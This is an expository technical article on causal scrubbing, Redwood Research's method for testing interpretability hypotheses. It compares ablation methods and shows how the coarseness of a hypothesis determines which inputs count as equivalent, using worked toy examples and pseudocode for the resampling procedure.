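# Causal scrubbing: how the coarseness of a hypothesis decides which inputs count as equivalent

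## What causal scrubbing tests

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its outputs. A researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram of what each part of the network computes. A program then runs the network while swapping internal values between inputs that the diagram treats as the same, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the explanation is right, the swaps should not reduce performance.

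The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing*, a sequence of four posts published in December 2022. Lawrence Chan and seven co-authors wrote the posts, which later papers usually cite as Chan et al. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still names causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a proposed mechanism. However, one of the eight later commented under the main post that little work had followed, partly because the method "makes your explanations look bad".

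### Networks, activations and loss

A neural network can be divided into components, each of which takes in numbers from earlier components, does a fixed calculation and passes numbers on. A computational graph of the network has a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. Researchers can choose how finely to divide the network. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a node might be a whole layer, a single neuron, or an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text.

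A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights are set during training and then stay fixed. The network holds the intermediate results it computes about a sentence in its activations, so a researcher testing a claim about its inner workings has to intervene on them.

Measuring how well a network performs requires a dataset of inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and a loss, which is a score for how wrong the network is (lower is better). A common choice is log loss, which equals −ln p when the network gives the correct label probability p. The loss on an input is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

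Redwood Research uses a single function f, where f(x) is the network's loss on an item x in the dataset D. Each item contains both an input and its label. The quantity to explain is the average of f over D. Other measures can replace loss, but in most applications the question is why a particular network gets low loss on a particular set of inputs.

### Removing a part and measuring

A mechanistic explanation identifies the components responsible for a network's behavior, the information each one carries, and how later components combine that information. Two different mechanisms can produce the same answers on every input in a dataset, so the answers alone are not enough to determine which one the network uses.

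Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with some other value, and then measuring the loss. The loss should rise if the component mattered and stay about the same if it did not. One example from Redwood Research is a study by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum of a small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face). They claimed that the network relied on certain key frequencies. Setting those frequencies to zero greatly raised the loss, while setting random other frequencies to zero had no effect.

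Choosing a replacement for the removed activation is harder than it seems. Suppose a component outputs −2 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, and the next component squares that output. The second component then normally produces 4 or 16.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. It is the simplest option to program, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which itself uses zero ablation for its main experiments, calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. In the example, the first component never outputs 0, and the second, which had only ever produced 4 or 16, now produces 0. The rest of the network wasn't trained to handle that value, so if the loss rises, the cause may be either the missing information or the unusual value.

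Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset, which is 1 in the example. The average is a more sensible guess than zero, but it can also be a value the component never outputs, as it is here. Researchers still use mean ablation widely to judge circuits, which are subsets of components that supposedly do a task by themselves. For instance, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) freezes everything outside the proposed circuit at its mean and checks whether the circuit still performs the task.

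Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, picked at random from the dataset. In the example the replacement is −2 or 4, each half of the time, so the second component still outputs 4 or 16. Its average output is 10, whereas under mean ablation it outputs 1. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes mean ablation as ablating with the average activation, and resampling as averaging the effects of many ablations. Redwood Research prefers resampling because researchers who say that a component "doesn't matter" usually mean that its activation holds no information relevant to the task. They seldom mean that no later part of the network uses its output. They could test that stronger claim by filling the activation with huge numbers, which would wreck almost any real network. A network may depend on the activation having its usual spread of values even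 if the activation holds no relevant information. Resampling keeps that spread and removes only the link between the value and the present input.

*Causal scrubbing* gives two toy cases in its appendix where the choice of ablation changes the conclusion. In one, a network predicts a number, and one of its modules is irrelevant to the data at hand, but setting that module to its mean activation makes the predictions larger. Mean ablation therefore makes the module look useful on inputs where the predictions are already too high, and improves the score on inputs where they are too low.

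The other case concerns a network trained with dropout, a technique that switches components off at random during training. The network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but when M2 is switched off, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Setting M2's output to zero therefore makes M2 look unused, while replacing it with M2's output on some other input lowers performance significantly. The network is somewhat unrealistic, according to the appendix, but it shows how replacing an output with a fixed value can hide the role of a component that the network uses all the time.

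Li and Janson (2024) question whether resampling is the cleanest test. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, they separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the present input. Spoofing is the arrival of false information, which makes the network treat one input as another or leaves it with contradictory signals. To isolate deletion, they replace the activation with the constant that raises the loss least. They tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss by only 17.7% as much as resampling did and 33.0% as much as mean ablation did, so by this measure resampling adds more spoofing than mean ablation does.

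How much this counts against Redwood Research depends on the question being asked. Li and Janson want to know how much a component contributes, and spoofing distorts that measurement. But spoofing is informative when testing the claim that a component carries nothing relevant. If false information from the component can disrupt the rest of the network, then the rest of the network uses that information, which is evidence against the claim. The size of the rise in loss is still a poor guide to how much information the component held, so the test can show that a claim is not exactly true without showing how close to true it is.

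Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) defend mean ablation instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers with most weights set to zero so that the circuits would be easier to read. In early results, they found it much harder for circuits to keep performing well when the supposedly irrelevant nodes were resampled than when those nodes were frozen at their means, and they used means. They argue that a strange value matters only if the circuit depends on nodes the researcher has called irrelevant, and that it should then hurt performance far more often than help. On that view, mean ablation rarely makes a bad explanation look good. The dropout network is an exception, and Gao and colleagues accept that they can reduce but not eliminate the risk from removing variation.

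The choice of ablation method can also decide whether there is a finding at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs from which they were extracted. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, but in none under mean ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from specialisation. Resampling is better justified than zero or mean ablation, but I read these results as showing that it still affects the measurements.

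### A hypothesis as two graphs and a correspondence

All three ablations suit claims about which components are important, but not claims about what information each component processes, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A researcher who thinks that a component checks whether a number exceeds 3 learns little from deleting it, because the loss would also rise if the component checked whether the number exceeds 5.

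Causal scrubbing closes this gap by asking for the explanation in a fixed form. A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a graph of the model. It must give the same output as f on every item in the dataset, but the researcher may redraw it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms or grouping several calculations into one node.
- I is a simpler graph, the one that supposedly explains the model. Each of its nodes computes a value from the input, and that value is the node's feature.
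- c is a correspondence that maps each node of I to a node of G. Different nodes of I go to different nodes of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have an arrow between the matching nodes. Input maps to input and output to output.

Redwood Research illustrates the definition with a toy model. Each item consists of three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a label that is true or false. In the model, components A, B and C read the input, D reads all three of them, and the loss compares D's output with the label. The hypothesis is that the model checks whether the first number or the second exceeds 3:

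| Node of I | Feature | Node of G |
|---|---|---|
| A′ | Is z₁ greater than 3? | A |
| B′ | Is z₂ greater than 3? | B |
| D′ | Is A′ or B′ true? | D |
| none | none | C |

C has no counterpart in I, so under the hypothesis C is irrelevant, as is the third number. The hypothesis also predicts some of the model's mistakes. The model should get the item (1, 2, 9) with the label "true" wrong, because neither of the first two numbers exceeds 3. If it gets such items right, the explanation is missing something.

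Consider two items, (5, 6, 7, true) and (8, 0, 4, true). The first number exceeds 3 in both, so A′ has the same value on both, and one may run the model on the first item with A's activation from the second. If the hypothesis is correct, this swap should not change the loss. D's activation can also be swapped between these items because the OR is true for both, but B's cannot, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's activation can come from any item, which is resampling ablation. Resampling ablation is thus a special case of causal scrubbing. To ablate a single module, one writes a hypothesis in which only that module is irrelevant.

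The correspondence only pairs nodes, with no rule for translating "true" into an activation. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether inputs that share a feature are interchangeable at the matching component, which is a weaker claim than "A represents whether the first number exceeds 3". Redwood Research considers this enough for a meaningful test, but acknowledges that some incorrect hypotheses will pass.

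Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should not change the output if the hypothesis is right. Interchange interventions, the other popular method in the 2026 review, are a stricter test because they also include swaps that should change the output, and the researcher checks whether it changes as predicted. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, accordingly ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal approaches and full causal abstraction, the theory to which interchange interventions belong, as the strictest.

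The test is permissive only in a relative sense, because it is hard to pass in practice. Gao and colleagues drew heavily on causal scrubbing to validate their circuits, and they report that the circuits do not fully meet its standard, even though they had trained the models to be readable. Values that they took to mean the same thing could be swapped on some tasks but not on others.

### Who chooses the test

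Redwood Research tried the method on two small transformers. One classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The other is a language model with two layers of attention, studied for induction, which means predicting B after A when the text has already contained A followed by B. In both cases, Redwood made the swaps its explanation permitted throughout the network at once, and the model kept only part of its performance.

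A single score for a whole explanation is attractive, but it is hard to tell what a good score shows when the hypothesis being tested also determines how strict the test is. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote of the scores from their own experiments, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher who writes the hypothesis decides which inputs count as equivalent, and therefore which activations the test can swap. If the hypothesis says that A represents whether z₁ is greater than 3, an input where z₁ is 5 can trade activations at A with one where z₁ is 8. If it says instead that A represents the exact value of z₁, those two inputs can no longer trade, and the test becomes easier even though the model and dataset are the same.

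## How a hypothesis sorts inputs into equivalent groups

Each node in the explaining graph I computes a feature that has exactly one value on each item in the dataset. Items that share a value form an equivalence class. These classes partition the dataset, so each item belongs to exactly one class. Causal scrubbing permits a swap at a node only when the two items are in the same class for that node.

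Take the toy model again, with the hypothesis that it checks whether the first or the second number exceeds 3, and give it a dataset of six items:

| Item | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6 | 7 | true |
| Q | 8 | 0 | 4 | true |
| R | 2 | 7 | 1 | true |
| S | 1 | 2 | 9 | true |
| T | 3 | 3 | 5 | false |
| U | 0 | 1 | 6 | false |

The hypothesis sorts these items differently at each component:

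| Component | Feature | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Is z₁ greater than 3? | {P, Q} and {R, S, T, U} |
| B | Is z₂ greater than 3? | {P, R} and {Q, S, T, U} |
| D | Is either of them greater than 3? | {P, Q, R} and {S, T, U} |
| C | none | {P, Q, R, S, T, U} |

At A, the items whose first numbers are 5 and 8 form one class, and those whose first numbers are 2, 1, 3 and 0 form the other. For instance, the program may run the model on T with A's activation from U. T is just below the threshold and U is far below it, but the feature has the same value on both.

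The unrestricted swaps at C don't need a separate rule, as Redwood Research shows in its appendix. One can represent an "unimportant" component such as C by adding a node to the explaining graph that has the same value on every input, which puts the whole dataset in a single class.

Causal scrubbing can treat some inputs as equivalent and others as different. If a node supposedly detects whether the input is even, for instance, its activation on an even input can be replaced with its activation on any other even input. Other methods for finding circuits treat either all inputs as equivalent or no two of them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents ACDC, a program that searches a network for connections it can remove without making the hypothesis much worse. A connection that ACDC keeps carries the activation from the present input, so no two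 inputs count as equivalent there, while a connection that it removes carries an activation from some other input, so all inputs do. Path patching also tests only whether a path matters for the task, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

### What the test leaves out

The scrubbing program uses a feature only to choose replacement activations. It computes the feature on the current input and on all the others, then keeps the inputs whose values match the current input's. Because only equality matters, renaming A′'s values from true and false to 1 and 0 would not change the test, and neither would replacing the feature with its opposite, "z₁ is at most 3". Two researchers would therefore get identical scores even if one called A a detector of large numbers and the other called it a detector of small numbers.

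The test also doesn't check how a component encodes the value. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a 2023 example in which x₀ is always positive and a node of the model holds 1/x₀, but one of the two proposed explanations has x₀ at that node. Two inputs have the same x₀ exactly when they have the same 1/x₀, so the classes are identical, the swaps have no effect, and both explanations get a perfect score. The paper calls this the extensional equivalence problem. Two procedures are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input considered, however they compute it. Interchange interventions can't distinguish these two explanations either, so the weakness isn't unique to causal scrubbing.

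The encoding hardly matters to someone who only wants to know which facts about the input reach which parts of the network. But someone who wants to make the network behave as if x₀ were larger would edit the activation in the wrong direction if they relied on the first explanation that passed, because increasing the stored number has the opposite effect.

A bigger limitation in practice is that the swaps can expose a grouping that is too coarse but not one that is too fine. Redwood Research describes the test as checking that a node of I and the matching component have the same equivalence classes. But every swap is between two items in the same class of I, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats as a special case of an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis groups items that the network treats differently, swapping them can raise the loss. If it separates items that the network treats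 alike, they are never swapped, so the loss doesn't change. Suppose A compares z₁ with 3 and outputs only the answer. The hypothesis that A represents the exact value of z₁ would still pass, even though that value can't be recovered from A's activation.

### Coarser in values

The numbers 0 to 7 make a simpler dataset for comparing partitions. Suppose a network takes one of these eight numbers as its input, each equally likely, and a node in the hypothesis computes some feature of it. The feature could be the number itself, the consecutive pair it belongs to, the half it belongs to, or nothing at all:

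| Feature | Classes | Permitted swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | {0} {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} {6} {7} | 8 × 1² = 8 |
| Pair | {0, 1} {2, 3} {4, 5} {6, 7} | 4 × 2² = 16 |
| Half | {0, 1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6, 7} | 2 × 4² = 32 |
| None | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} | 1 × 8² = 64 |

These swaps are ordered, so running 0 with the activation from 1 and running 1 with the activation from 0 count as two swaps. The count also includes self-swaps, because the program can draw an input as its own replacement. A class of n inputs therefore allows n² swaps. When the feature is the exact number, all 8 swaps replace an activation with itself. Grouping the inputs into pairs allows 8 swaps that use an activation from a different input, grouping them into halves allows 24, and putting them all in one group allows 56.

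Merging a class of m inputs with a class of n inputs adds 2mn swaps, since each input in one class can now replace each input in the other, and vice versa. Merging the two halves therefore adds 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 swaps. After a merger, the test still includes all the earlier swaps.

One partition refines another if each of its classes fits inside a class of the other. The pairs refine the halves because {0, 1} and {2, 3} fit inside the lower half, and {4, 5} and {6, 7} fit inside the upper half. This makes the pairs finer and the halves coarser. Likewise, one hypothesis is coarser in values than another if its feature at a node merges some of the other's classes without splitting any.

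Each partition in the table refines all the ones below it, but in many pairs of partitions, neither refines the other. One such pair is the halves and the partition by parity, whose classes are {0, 2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. Of these two, only parity allows 0 to trade with 6, and only the halves allow 0 to trade with 1. Both permit 32 swaps, but the two tests would catch different mistakes.

Comparing the number of swaps can be misleading even when the numbers differ. The even-or-odd feature permits twice as many swaps as the pairs do, but it isn't coarser than the pairs because it forbids swapping 0 and 1. Another feature with two values, "is the number 0?", permits 1² + 7² = 50 swaps. That is more than the halves permit, but 0 is alone in its class, so this node's swaps never test what the network does with 0. A larger count means that the test covers more combinations in total, but a researcher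 can be sure that it includes all the swaps in the smaller test only when one partition refines the other.

Any two partitions have a common refinement, which keeps two inputs together only if both partitions do. Redwood Research uses the same idea to define the "join" of two hypotheses, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. When the two explaining graphs have the same shape, giving each node the values of both features produces the join. Joining the halves with the even-or-odd feature gives {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 6} and {5, 7}, which permit 16 swaps. Joining the pairs with the even-or-odd feature puts every number in its own class. Swaps can test a claim about either of those two features alone, but they can't test anything if a cautious researcher allows that the component might represent both.

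### Coarser in structure

A hypothesis can also be coarse in the structure of its graph, which has the opposite effect on the number of swaps. A structurally coarser hypothesis treats several model components as one node, so the program takes all their activations from a single replacement input. If the components are separate nodes, each can take its activation from a different input. When several components compute one feature, Redwood Research allows either version, so the researcher has to choose.

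Suppose that, under a hypothesis, two components each represent which half of the range 0 to 7 the input is in, and the present input is 2. If the components are separate nodes, each can take its activation from 0, 1, 2 or 3 independently, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. If they are one node, both must take their activations from the same input, which leaves 4. The 16 combinations include those 4, so separate nodes give the stricter test. Over all eight inputs, there are 128 combinations for separate nodes and 32 for the combined node.

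The extra combinations can decide whether the hypothesis passes. Let x be the number, and let h be 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half. Suppose the first component outputs x, the second outputs h − x, and the next component adds them to get h. If both activations come from the same input in the lower half, the sum is correctly 0. If the first comes from input 0 and the second from input 3, both in the lower half, the sum is 0 + (0 − 3) = −3, which the next component never outputs on a real input. The two components therefore represent the half jointly but not separately, and combining the nodes hides that difference.

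The same choice exists for components that are unimportant under the hypothesis. Two such components have 8 × 8 = 64 possible combinations of activations for each input if the activations can come from different inputs, but only 8 if they must come from the same one. Redwood considers both to be reasonable tests of subtly different hypotheses.

*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) divides abstraction into value merge, variable merge, and marginalization, which removes a variable. Merging values makes a hypothesis coarser in values, merging variables makes it coarser in structure, and marginalization resembles leaving C out of the explaining graph. All three simplify the description of the network, but in causal scrubbing, merging values or leaving a component out adds swaps, while merging components removes them. It is therefore only safe to say that a coarser hypothesis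 faces a harder test if "coarser" refers to values.

### Specific, accurate and comprehensive

Redwood Research describes changes to a hypothesis as making it more specific, more accurate or more comprehensive, and avoids the word "coarse". A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Researchers can make a hypothesis more specific by merging feature values or by splitting one node into several. For example, Redwood Research compares a one-node explanation with a three-node explanation that has the same input-output mapping. It calls the three-node explanation more specific because that explanation needs three activations that are important in different ways.

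In Redwood's sense, "A represents whether z₁ exceeds 3" is a more specific hypothesis than "A represents the exact value of z₁", even though it sounds vaguer. Under the exact-value hypothesis, any detail of z₁ could matter to the rest of the network. The threshold hypothesis can be wrong in more ways because it claims that only whether z₁ exceeds 3 matters.

Making a hypothesis more comprehensive usually splits its classes of equivalent inputs into smaller ones. The researcher either includes paths through the network that the earlier version treated as unimportant or restricts the swaps allowed at some node. The earlier version had a single class for each unimportant path, and including the path divides that class into several.

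Making a hypothesis more accurate means changing a feature to better match what the component computes. This often moves inputs between classes without making the partition finer or coarser. For example, one version of the hypothesis about Redwood Research's parenthesis classifier was that two of its attention heads check whether a string has equal numbers of open and closed parentheses. Redwood's summary of the results gives a revised version in which the heads also check that the string starts with an open parenthesis. The string ")(()" has two of each, so under the count alone it is in the same class as "()()". Under the revised feature, it is in the same class as "((((" because both strings fail the check. The revision therefore allows ")(()" to be swapped with "((((" but no longer with "()()". If the score improves after such a change, the reason can't just be that removing swaps made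 the test easier, as it could be after making the partition finer.

### When no two inputs match

If the feature is the exact number, the hypothesis passes the 0-to-7 test no matter how the network works, because every swap replaces an activation with itself. In a comment under Redwood Research's main post, Neel Nanda describes "no inputs are equivalent" as the null hypothesis, the position of someone who knows nothing about the model. Unlike a null hypothesis in statistics, which researchers usually hope the data will reject, this one always passes. An explanation is informative to the extent that it permits swaps that change activations and the network maintains its performance under them.

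A researcher can also end up with an untestable hypothesis by accident. Redwood's example is a hypothesis that depends on a text having particular names at particular positions. If no other text in the dataset has those names in those positions, there is nothing to swap, and the loss is the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. Writing more such texts would help, but the researcher would then be explaining the average loss on a slightly different dataset.

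Whether a feature is too fine therefore depends on the dataset. All six items in the toy dataset have different first numbers, so the exact value of z₁ puts each one in its own class. In a dataset of 10,000 items whose first numbers are spread evenly over the integers from 0 to 9, the same feature would produce ten classes of 1,000 items each. The swaps would then test whether A can do without the second and third numbers.

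Grouping inputs by the exact value of a continuous feature almost always leaves too few inputs to swap within each class. Two photographs seldom have exactly the same average brightness, for example, so nearly every class would contain a single photograph unless the researcher also allowed swaps between close values. Rounding the brightness would make the classes larger, but it would also make the hypothesis coarser.

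Redwood Research has another way to test claims about continuous quantities, one that also tests the encoding. The researcher writes a formula for the activation that the component should have on each input, and rewrites the component's output as the formula's prediction plus the error. The sum is the original output, so the rewritten graph still computes f. Under the hypothesis, only the prediction matters, so the error can come from any input. If the formula is bad, the errors contain information that the network needs, and swapping them should damage its performance.

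This version can separate x₀ from 1/x₀. Suppose the component holds 1/x₀ and the present input has x₀ = 2, so the activation is 0.5. If the formula is 1/x₀, the error is zero on every input and swapping errors changes nothing. If the formula is x₀, the prediction is 2, and the error from an input with x₀ = 4 is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75. Adding that error to the prediction gives −1.75, but the component only outputs positive numbers. However, the researcher now needs a formula as well as a feature. In their draft, Chan and colleagues also called the freedom to rewrite the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

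Two features can also be indistinguishable because the dataset is too small. If both features group every item in it the same way, they permit the same swaps, even if they would differ on other inputs. None of the six items has a first number of 4, so "z₁ exceeds 3" and "z₁ exceeds 4" produce the same classes, and the test can't distinguish them. Adding an item with a first number of 4 would separate them. "z₁ exceeds 5" already produces different classes, because it moves P into the class with the smaller numbers.

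Two dissimilar features can sort a dataset into the same groups. Any whole number is a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Suppose one feature is whether a number is greater than 3, and the other is whether its sum includes a 4. Among the numbers 0 to 7, both are true of only 4, 5, 6 and 7, so a hypothesis would get the same score on this dataset with either feature. But 8 is greater than 3 and its sum doesn't include a 4, so a network that used one feature could treat 8 quite differently from a network that used the other.

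## How the groups become resampled runs of the model

The equivalence classes determine which swaps are allowed at each node, but a score for the whole explanation requires swaps at every node in the same run. Redwood Research combines these swaps with a recursive procedure that starts at the network's output and works back to its input. In a later comment under the main post, one author guessed that a simpler method would not have been enough, because he saw no way to get a single number for a whole explanation without applying every intervention at once.

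### The procedure

The program first draws a reference input at random from the dataset and uses it as the current input. It starts at the output node and goes through that node's parents, which are the components that feed into it. A parent is important if the explaining graph has a matching node and arrow. For each important parent, the program draws a new input that has the same value as the current input for that parent's feature. It then moves to that parent and repeats the process with the new input as the current one.

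Unimportant parents don't have to match anything, so the program draws one random item from the whole dataset and uses their ordinary activations on it. Once it reaches the input, it calculates the components in the usual order, up to the loss. In pseudocode:

```
scrub(node, current):
    if node is an input node:
        return its value on current
    other = any random item
    for each parent of the matching component in G:
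        if the parent is important:
            new = random item with the same feature value
                  as current at that parent
            activation[parent] = scrub(parent's node in I, new)
        else:
            activation[parent] = ordinary activation on other
    return the component's output, given these activations

scrubbed loss = average of scrub(output node, reference)
                over many random reference inputs
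```

Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as a blacklist of interventions. In every run, the program tries to make every swap that the hypothesis does not rule out.

### One run of the "exceeds 3" example

To trace a run of the toy model with numbers, suppose A outputs 1 if z₁ exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, B does the same for z₂, and C outputs z₃. D gives the label "true" a probability of 90% if A or B outputs 1, and 10% if neither does. Redwood Research also splits the input into its separate numbers, so z₂ and z₃ are unimportant parents of A, and z₁ and z₃ are unimportant parents of B.

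Here is one possible run on the six items from the previous section, P to U:

| What the program needs | What the draw must match | Candidates | Item drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input | nothing | all six | Q = (8, 0, 4, true) |
| Label | Q's label, "true" | P, Q, R, S | S, which gives "true" |
| Item for D | Q: z₁ or z₂ exceeds 3 | P, Q, R | R = (2, 7, 1, true) |
| Item for A | R: z₁ doesn't exceed 3 | R, S, T, U | U = (0, 1, 6, false) |
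| z₁ for A | U: z₁ is 0 | U | U, which gives 0 |
| z₂ and z₃ for A | nothing | all six | P, which gives 6 and 7 |
| Item for B | R: z₂ exceeds 3 | P, R | P = (5, 6, 7, true) |
| z₂ for B | P: z₂ is 6 | P | P, which gives 6 |
| z₁ and z₃ for B | nothing | all six | T, which gives 3 and 5 |
| Item for C | nothing | all six | S = (1, 2, 9, true) |

A runs on (0, 6, 7) and outputs 0, B runs on (3, 6, 5) and outputs 1, and C runs on S and outputs 9. D therefore gives "true" a probability of 90%, so the loss is 0.11. The intact network has the same loss on Q, even though A outputs 1 and B outputs 0 in that run.

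This run keeps only the reference input's label. None of R's numbers reach the network either, because the program uses R only to decide which classes to draw from for A and B. Since A and B must match R, not Q, their outputs can swap, which tests the claim that D uses only whether at least one of them is 1.

The scrubbed loss averages 0.47 over all permitted runs, the same as the intact loss. Most of it comes from S, the only item the model would get wrong if the hypothesis were true.

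Now suppose D gives "true" a probability of 90% only if C's output is also below 8. The network's answers on the six items don't change, because S is the only item whose third number is 8 or more, and it gets 10% anyway. The intact loss is still 0.47, so running the intact network on these items can't reveal that D uses C. But in the run above, D receives a 9 from C and gives "true" only 10%, so the loss is 2.30. The program draws S for C in one run out of six, which raises the average scrubbed loss to about 0.65.

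Each draw must match on the parent's feature. The pseudocode in the draft by Chan and colleagues matches on the current node's feature instead, which contradicts their description and would make even a correct hypothesis fail. At D, it would allow any item for A and any item for B as long as one of the first two numbers in each item exceeds 3. A could run on R, where z₁ is 2, and B on Q, where z₂ is 0. Both would output 0, and D would give the output for neither number exceeding 3. The published version fixes this error.

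### Why the graph becomes a tree

In the run above, A, B and C each received a different set of three numbers, whereas a network normally processes one input at a time. Redwood Research describes such runs by redrawing the graph as a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path from input to output. Replacing an activation with one from another item is then the same as replacing every copy of the input upstream of that activation with that item.

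The tree makes it possible to test claims about several stages of a calculation in one run, because the program only changes copies of the input and every important component still does its own calculation. If the program overwrote A's activation instead, it would erase what A had calculated from its own inputs, so the same run couldn't also test which numbers A uses.

The tree also lets one component carry different information to different parts of the network. Suppose a component outputs z₁, one later component checks whether z₁ exceeds 3, and another checks whether z₁ is even. If z₁ is 8 on the current input, the copy that feeds the size check can run on an input where z₁ is 5, while the copy that feeds the parity check runs on one where z₁ is 2. If there were only one copy, the replacement value of z₁ would have to be both even and greater than 3.

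*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes causal scrubbing as resampling ablation on the tree version of the model. Causal scrubbing ablates both the proposed circuit and everything outside it, and a single run can draw on any number of other inputs. In Redwood's parenthesis experiment, one run combined up to 51.

The program follows one path at a time through the original graph instead of building the tree, but it visits a node again for every path that leads from it to the output. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explaining graph. Suppose the graph has 20 layers of two nodes each, and each node takes input from both nodes in the layer below. An ordinary run calculates each of the 40 nodes once, but a scrubbed run has to follow 2²⁰ paths, which is more than a million.

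A reply to a reader's question under the main post confirmed that the computation required is exponential in the worst case and mentioned several efforts to fix this. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because each path needs part of a forward pass (a run of the network from input to output). Its own program, ACDC, can test each hypothesis quickly but has many connections to search.

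Unimportant components add little computation, because the program takes their ordinary activations and doesn't follow their inputs any further. An explanation with few nodes therefore takes little compute to test, even on a large network. Detailed explanations with many crossing arrows, which make the most claims about how the network works, take more.

### Whether to draw unimportant inputs together

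The hypothesis does not specify whether unimportant components take their activations from the same item, and the number of options grows with the number of components. Suppose there are four unimportant components, two feeding one important node and two feeding another. The program could use one random item for all four, one for each pair, or one for each component. If the inputs are the numbers 0 to 7, these options allow 8, 64 and 4,096 combinations.

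Separate draws make the hypothesis more specific, because each larger set of combinations contains the smaller ones. They also test whether the network depends on the usual relationship between the components' activations, which shared draws preserve.

In the pseudocode, unimportant parents of the same node share a random item, while those of different nodes get different ones. Redwood Research argues in its appendix that giving every unimportant parent its own item would make the result depend on how the researcher happened to draw the graph. For example, a researcher could draw an attention layer with twelve heads as one node, which would need one random item, or as twelve nodes, which would need twelve.

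Rewriting the graph can make this even more arbitrary. A component that always outputs 0 could be rewritten as the sum of two components that output x and −x. The sum is still 0 if both run on the same number, but if they run on separate numbers from 0 to 7, it can be anything from −7 to 7, so the rewrite has added noise. Splitting a component this way makes no difference when unimportant parents of the same node share an item.

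Redwood Research also wants the inputs to the tree to be "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations from the training data, though it isn't sure which ones matter. Sharing an item by default also makes hypotheses easier to write, because if every draw were separate, researchers would have to add claims about which components belong together just to avoid a very high loss.

The default doesn't keep every activation realistic, though. In the example, C's activation came from a real item, but A ran on (0, 6, 7), which isn't in the dataset. A real network might produce an activation on such a mixture that it never normally produces. Resampling ablation avoids unfamiliar values when it replaces one component's activation, but it doesn't guarantee this for components that the program runs on mixed inputs.

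### What scrubbing preserves

The appendix also proves two results about the items that reach the copies of the input. To do this, Redwood Research first rewrites the two graphs so that every node of G has a counterpart in I. It combines the unimportant parents of each important node, and everything upstream of them, into one node with a single path from the input. Researchers who want separate draws can keep the nodes separate, which makes the choice explicit in the graph.

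The first result is that scrubbing preserves the joint distribution of the inputs to each node of the explaining graph. In symbols, if v₁, …, vₖ are the feature values that arrive at a node, then

P_scrubbed(v₁, …, vₖ) = P_dataset(v₁, …, vₖ).

At D′, for example, the inputs are the answers to "does z₁ exceed 3?" and "does z₂ exceed 3?" Both answers are yes for only P, one of the six items, so both are yes in one scrubbed run out of six. Each answer is yes for two of the six items, so if the answers were independent, both would be yes in only one run out of nine. The published statement of the result uses the word "product", which would imply independence, but its proof and the earlier draft both use "joint".

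The proof relies on an item's replacement having the same distribution as the item itself. If the program draws one of the six items at random and then replaces it with a random member of the same class, each item still has a one-in-six chance of being the result. For instance, the reference input is in {P, Q, R} half the time, and in those runs R has a one-in-three chance of becoming the item for D. R can't become D's item otherwise, so its overall chance is one in six. The same argument applies at every step back towards the input. Because the new items match the current item on every feature that arrives at a node, those features occur together as often as they do in the dataset.

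This result applies to the features in the explaining graph but not to the activations in the network. It is also a weak guarantee by itself, because an ordinary run, which uses the same item for every copy of the input, preserves the same distributions without testing the hypothesis.

The second result uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is, to distinguish scrubbing from an ordinary run. The entropy of a random choice X, in bits, is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. If N outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so a random integer from 0 to 7 has 3 bits.

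Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the items at the n copies of the input. Scrubbing uses the distribution with the highest entropy, H(X₁, …, Xₙ), among those that preserve the joint inputs to each node. This makes the copies as independent of one another as the hypothesis allows. On a finite dataset, this distribution is unique.

To see why, let x be the inputs to a node of the explaining graph, y its output, and z the values on the other branches of the tree. Since x determines y,

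H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − MI(x; z | y).

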